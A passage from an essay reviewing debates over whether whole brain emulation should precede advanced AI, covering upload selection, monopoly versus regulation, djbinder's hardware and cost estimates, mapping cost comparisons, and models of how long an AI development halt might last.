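Benson-Tilsen makes no strong claim that neuroscience has helped AI much so far. He explains that brain emulation hasn't advanced far enough to produce findings useful to AI. But there is already commercial demand for such findings. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) put the company's valuation at $2.5 billion. Flourish wants to build AI that uses much less power than large language models, and plans a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. Its research will include cortical columns, structures that neuroscientists think are important for processing information.

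The founders are looking for what they call the brain's "core algorithm". Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) points out that there may be no single such algorithm, and that the company has not shown a working system that matches its ambitions. The investment is therefore good evidence of demand but poor evidence that the approach works. It also counts somewhat against AlexMennen's division of the field, since a company that wants brain-inspired AI is buying scanning equipment. The company's interest in the cortex also reverses the order Byrnes recommends.

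*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a reason to doubt that the demand will last. It judges that emulations, even versions simplified to run more cheaply, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, complete uploads would be less useful, and AI companies would have less reason to copy whole brains. Benson-Tilsen's concern could still apply, because a company might want only one learning rule from the brain.

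A commenter objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway, so a leak from emulation research would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answered that anyone planning to use uploads assumes they will have some important ability that AI still lacks. If they do, the project will have put that ability into a computer before it finishes the upload. This is a good reply to people who want uploads for their intelligence, but a weaker one to AlexMennen, who values them partly for their human goals. An upload no smarter than existing AI could still be useful if people had more reason to trust it than the AI.

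In the 2016 thread, someone asked why an intelligence explosion should wait for human uploads when researchers would surely emulate other primates first. An emulated primate that had a better memory and ran faster might do almost as well. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that while one team worked its way up from mice to humans, another could take the emulated mouse, multiply its cortex and train it. A defender of emulation thought that a mouse would never become superintelligent however long it ran, and that a superintelligence descended from a chimpanzee would probably be safer than one built from language models. Benson-Tilsen was more concerned about what other people would do with the parts of an emulated brain. Nobody knows how much intelligence extra cortex would add, but an enlarged mouse brain would start without any human's values.

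### Whether connectomics is an exception

Byrnes largely agreed with Benson-Tilsen about projects aimed at complete human uploads. He defended connectomics because he thought the dangerous facts about the cortex were already available from thousands of smaller studies, while the facts about innate drives were not. He was also less worried about partial copies of what a brain already knows, since language models are very good at applying existing knowledge. He thought the danger lay in how the brain works out something new, which a snapshot of its wiring does little to reveal.

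Benson-Tilsen was unsure about connectomics but doubted that anyone could reliably tell helpful brain research from harmful. He compared funders to buyers at a used-car lot who can't recognise the good deal that is probably there. He also doubted that research on drives alone would explain how a mind's values stay stable as it becomes more intelligent, because that seems to require understanding intelligence itself. Byrnes thought it might be enough to give an AI a good disposition, as parents hope to do with children whose later decisions they can't predict.

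They also disagree about how long it will take to reach human-level AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is more likely than not over twenty years away, and that norms and treaties could delay it considerably. As a rough illustration, he said that an extra 0.1% chance of learning to align AI with human values would not be worth shortening a thirty-year pause by two years. Byrnes puts the chance of having more than twenty years somewhat below half and doubts that anyone could stop basic research, so he is more willing to accept a small risk of speeding up AI to get useful data.

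AlexMennen's advice to favour scanning holds up better in this exchange than the larger plan to hasten uploads. Byrnes supports scanning for its own sake, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that it might do more good than harm. But AlexMennen wanted scans as a step towards uploads, which also require someone to build the neuron models eventually.

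## Do proposals to build emulations first still make sense?

Uploads could make AI safer even if nobody bred smarter ones. The main proposals for building them first rely mostly on an upload's human character or its speed, so they avoid much of the value drift that worries AlexMennen. But these proposals need uploads that run fast and exist before AI makes them unnecessary.

### What the uploads would do

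*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) summarises three reasons Bostrom gave for thinking uploads are a safer path to AGI. First, people have long experience of human minds, so they could predict how uploads would behave, and uploads could also understand people. Second, uploads should have human values. Third, emulation takes huge investments in scanning and recording equipment, so other people could see it coming and prepare, whereas one scientific insight might suddenly speed up other kinds of AI.

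Mineault and colleagues find each of Bostrom's reasons easy to criticize. People may be unable to follow minds that think much faster than they do, human motives include aggression and a desire for power, and coarse early emulations might speed up work on the next ones. But they note that uploads only have to be safer than the alternatives, which is also AlexMennen's standard. None of Bostrom's reasons requires making uploads smarter, and the first two apply best to unaltered uploads.

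Eth expects de novo AI to become more powerful than uploads eventually, because its designers don't have to follow the brain's design. He wants uploads to build that AI, since they would think faster and more intelligently than biological humans and so have a better chance of doing it safely. Uploads might need to be altered to be more intelligent, but not to think faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Eth thinks emulation is especially promising if the people scanned are particularly moral. It also warns that an upload may be less moral than the original person, because its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

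A researcher who goes by davidad has a plan for uploading humans that doesn't involve making anyone smarter. In a ten-minute talk, davidad called it the first concrete plan they had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding". The plan's supporters debated it with davidad in a 2023 LessWrong dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The dialogue's organiser, jacobjacob, explained that the plan is appealing because it would simply speed up alignment researchers, who try to give AI the goals its makers intend.

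This avoids the drift caused by breeding, but copying errors could also change a person. An early upload might lack synaptic plasticity, the changes in connections through which a brain learns. The dialogue's organisers recalled davidad saying that such an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. An uploaded researcher with this limitation could answer a short question but would lose track of a long project, and running them faster would not help.

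An emulation could also include the rules for learning but get them slightly wrong. In a 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the transition to advanced AI, the LessWrong user djbinder compares the likely result to long-term drug use. The upload would be recognisably the same person, but with altered emotions, learning and personality. So even a plan that never modifies anyone needs a way to check that the upload still has the original person's values.

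### Choosing the first people

AlexMennen expects the first volunteers to be risk-takers because early scanning will probably destroy the brain. Eth hopes for nanoscale probes, which would monitor a living brain from inside and might not destroy it. But djbinder doubts that any method could get millions of gigabytes of data out of a living brain without damaging it.

A commenter under AlexMennen's post suggested scanning the brains of people who had arranged to be frozen after death, since these donors would not have to give up years of life. The commenter also proposed handing out copies of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at cryonics conventions, so that cautious people would be among the first uploaded. This is a good answer to the problem of risk-taking, but nobody can interview or train a frozen brain, so someone would have to assess the donors while they were alive. It also may not help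 with AlexMennen's other concern, that the uploads who agree to breed themselves will be those who can tolerate making many broken copies. The commenter did not know whether cryonics enthusiasts would find that more or less horrifying than other people.

Another commenter wanted to train one volunteer in ethics, mathematics, rationality and brain biology, and then make the upload "a wise ruler". Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, describe a more detailed selection process, partly modelled on how NASA chose astronauts. They would invite volunteers aged 21 to 65 from around the world and exclude anyone convicted of a violent crime or diagnosed with certain psychiatric conditions. They want compassionate people who know AI research well, but would exclude the project's own staff, who might feel pressure to volunteer. The finalists would live with one another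 and the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

Parts of this process could make AlexMennen's selection problem worse. Feygin and colleagues would deter people with little interest by making the questionnaires rather long and tedious, and they hope that training will prompt doubtful candidates to withdraw early. Early withdrawal is good for informed consent, but it leaves the candidates who are keenest on an experiment that will probably kill them, and they may not be the most cautious.

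Feygin and colleagues would, if possible, upload a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them behaved badly. A commenter on AlexMennen's post also suggested uploading a group whose members could control one another. This is the most promising of these ideas, because it doesn't rely on an interview to predict how someone will behave with new powers. The members would have to be different people, though, since copies of one person would have the same blind spots.

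A group of uploads may also need more hardware than a single one. When a commenter worried about the mental health of a lone upload, AlexMennen replied that ten uploads at a tenth of the speed should cost about as much to run as one at full speed. That holds if calculation is the main expense. But ten uploads need ten times as much memory as one unless they take turns running, and djbinder expects memory to be the limit.

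### Monopoly, regulation and open access

AlexMennen prefers a monopoly or heavy regulation because one careless group could cause a disaster even if all the others were careful. If twenty independent groups had uploads, and each had a 5% chance of starting a disastrous intelligence explosion, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. With three licensed groups it would be 14%, and with a monopoly 5%.

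On these invented numbers, the monopoly is safer only if nobody could contain a disaster once it had begun. If other groups with uploads could contain it, having several groups would be an advantage, because no one could stop a monopoly that went wrong. A monopoly might also be more dangerous than any one of the twenty groups, because its leaders could use their uploads to take power without fear of a rival. Feygin and colleagues compare choosing the first upload to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have", yet they advise against a popular election. Regulating a few groups seems a better compromise than a monopoly, since it limits the number of possible accidents and leaves someone able to object.

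A critic of emulation-first warned on the Effective Altruism Forum that open access would also let sadists create large numbers of uploads and make them suffer. The proposal's supporter replied that this threat would lead people to police computing power more thoroughly. Such policing might work while uploads need very large computers, which are expensive and hard to hide, but it would become harder as hardware improved. A monopoly wouldn't solve the problem either unless outsiders could inspect how it treated its uploads.

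### How fast would an upload run?

To monitor AI systems closely, uploads must run much faster than biological humans. AlexMennen assumed that hardware would allow this, but djbinder's figures suggest otherwise. djbinder estimates that one upload would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and would run at no more than about five times human speed. djbinder calls these estimates rough, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the memo's appendices with the detailed arithmetic.

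The calculation starts with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. A simulation that updates everything 10,000 times a second needs about 80,000 operations per second for each synapse, or 1.4 × 10^19 once the neurons are included. An H100 can perform about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second of the kind that brain models use, so the simulation would need about 200,000 of them. Allowing the upload to learn roughly doubles the work. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so a more efficient program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it. After allowing for practical losses, djbinder expects this to cut the work by a factor of 10 to 50, and less precise arithmetic would halve what remains.

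After these savings, memory determines how many chips an upload needs. The state of the synapses takes up about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so one upload needs about 40,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 and the low estimate of 10,000 depend on also deleting many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to work in a detailed brain model. The hourly costs are based on a rent of $2 per chip per hour.

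The need to keep the chips in step limits the simulation's speed. The simulation advances 100 microseconds at a time, and every chip has to wait for the others before starting the next step. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds, and at ten times, at most 10. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11 microseconds. More chips could shorten the calculations, at greater cost. But at 100 times human speed, each step would last only one microsecond, about as long as a signal takes to cross the network and return.

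Existing simulations are much slower. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and guessed some of the wiring. The memo's upper limit is 600 times this speed, for a more detailed model.

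Simpler models might eventually be much faster. djbinder cites an estimate that matching the brain's cognitive work would take hundreds of times less computing power than the memo's figure. djbinder also thinks a smaller network trained to imitate a detailed emulation could probably reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour. It is much less clear whether the network could stay accurate for months, which alignment research would require.

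At five times human speed, uploads lose most of their expected advantage. Salamon's four-year lead over a rival would give four thousand years of work at a thousand times human speed, but only twenty at five times. The 20,000 chips that run one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. At full speed, an hour of the upload's thought would cost about $8,000, compared with $200 for a senior professional. For most monitoring, it would therefore be cheaper to hire forty people and give them AI tools. The upload would be worth the money only if the job needed one particular person to think quickly for a long time.

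The same figures make breeding uploads less alarming in the near term. A generation of 1,000 copies, each tested for one subjective year, would take 73 days instead of less than nine hours. It would cost about $70 billion and occupy 20 million H100s. That is a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2027, according to the forecast djbinder uses. Ordinary people would have time to notice such a project and intervene, even without fast uploads to help them.

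### Could uploads still come first?

In the 2016 thread, a commenter predicted that DeepMind would have a rat-level AI before the end of 2017. AlexMennen doubted it, but said it would be significant evidence that AGI would come before uploads if it happened. The prediction was premature, but AI has since gone far beyond that level in intellectual work. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A rat may still be better at some things, such as finding its way through an unfamiliar building. But AlexMennen meant the test to show which technology was ahead, and by that standard de novo AI is far ahead.

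Nobody has yet mapped the whole brain of a mouse, let alone emulated one. The male fruit fly map that Januszewski and Jain presented in September 2026 set a record with more than 166,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Recordings of neural activity are even further behind. According to Schons, the most complete recording of single neurons in any adult animal covers half of a worm's roughly 300 neurons and lasts a few minutes.

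*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation. In the companion essay, Schons, who led the work on the report, says that an accurate emulation of a brain the size of a fruit fly's could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

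Even the optimistic date is for a human emulation that would probably be generic, because Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation would lack any one person's memories and personality, so it would not be an upload in AlexMennen's sense. Researchers could not choose a trustworthy volunteer to emulate, and the emulation's values would be harder to predict than those of someone people already knew.

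Estimates of the cost of mapping a human brain vary enormously:

| Source | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mineault and colleagues | Electron microscopes, with people correcting the map | $20–59 trillion |
| davidad | 600,000 light microscopes for ten years | $120 billion |
| Schons | Current equipment prices, with mostly automatic correction | About $100 billion for the first brain |
| djbinder | 16,000 faster light microscopes for one year | About $4 billion |
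| davidad | 300 X-ray beamlines for ten years | $3 billion |

The highest estimate consists mostly of wages, and AI is quickly reducing the need for people to correct the maps. The other differences between the estimates depend largely on microscope speed. For the $120 billion estimate, davidad assumes that chemists swell the tissue elevenfold in each direction, so that a brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres fills 1.9 cubic metres. One light microscope would take about six million years to image it. The cheaper light microscopes in djbinder's estimate would have to combine speed and resolution that existing designs achieve only separately. X-rays are faster, but they can't easily distinguish the proteins that control how a neuron responds to signals. They would be enough only if researchers could infer those proteins from the shapes of the cells, and davidad gives about a 70% chance that the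 proteins will be a serious obstacle.

AI could shorten the work, but djbinder thinks uploads would still take at least about a year after human-level AI arrived. Researchers would need 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, partly because neurons grown in a dish take 1 to 3 months to mature. They would then spend 2 to 4 months testing the method on mice and another 2 to 4 months scanning a person. Without monkey tests, the total would be 7 to 20 months. A superintelligence might find a shortcut, though djbinder doubts it. Without a shortcut, Eth's uploads would arrive after human-level AI, too late to build the first such system but perhaps in time to help with its successors.

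### What a long halt would change

If governments halted AI development before it reached human level, uploads could still come first, but the halt might have to last for decades, because even Schons's optimistic date for uploads is more than twenty years away. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years and a 13% chance of lasting forty. The halt would also have to cover brain-like AI made from the partial results of emulation research.

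A halt that began after human-level AI but before superintelligence could be much shorter, because researchers could use the AI to build uploads in about a year. djbinder considers this the best case for spending money on emulation now. Suppose the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, uploads take *T* months to build, and earlier spending brings them forward by *d* months. The spending matters only if the halt would have collapsed between the new completion date and the old one. For small *d*, the probability of this is about *h* × *d* × e^(−*hT*), which is highest when *h* is 1/*T*.

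djbinder uses 12 months for *T* and estimates that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. The probability is then 0.9% at best, and djbinder uses 0.3% as more realistic. The memo also assumes a 10% chance that uploads would be useful, a 10% chance of a halt if they are, and a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million for the $100 million. Raising both 10% chances to 50% would make the result 25 times as large. djbinder thinks that $100 million is probably not worth spending but that $10 million might be, and expects the larger sum to speed up AI by only about a day.

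The same model suggests that a longer halt would help much more than faster emulation research. If the expected length of the halt rose from 12 months to 24, its chance of lasting the year needed to build uploads would rise from 37% to 61%. Saving nine days on emulation would add less than one percentage point. Nobody knows what it would take to double the expected length of the halt.
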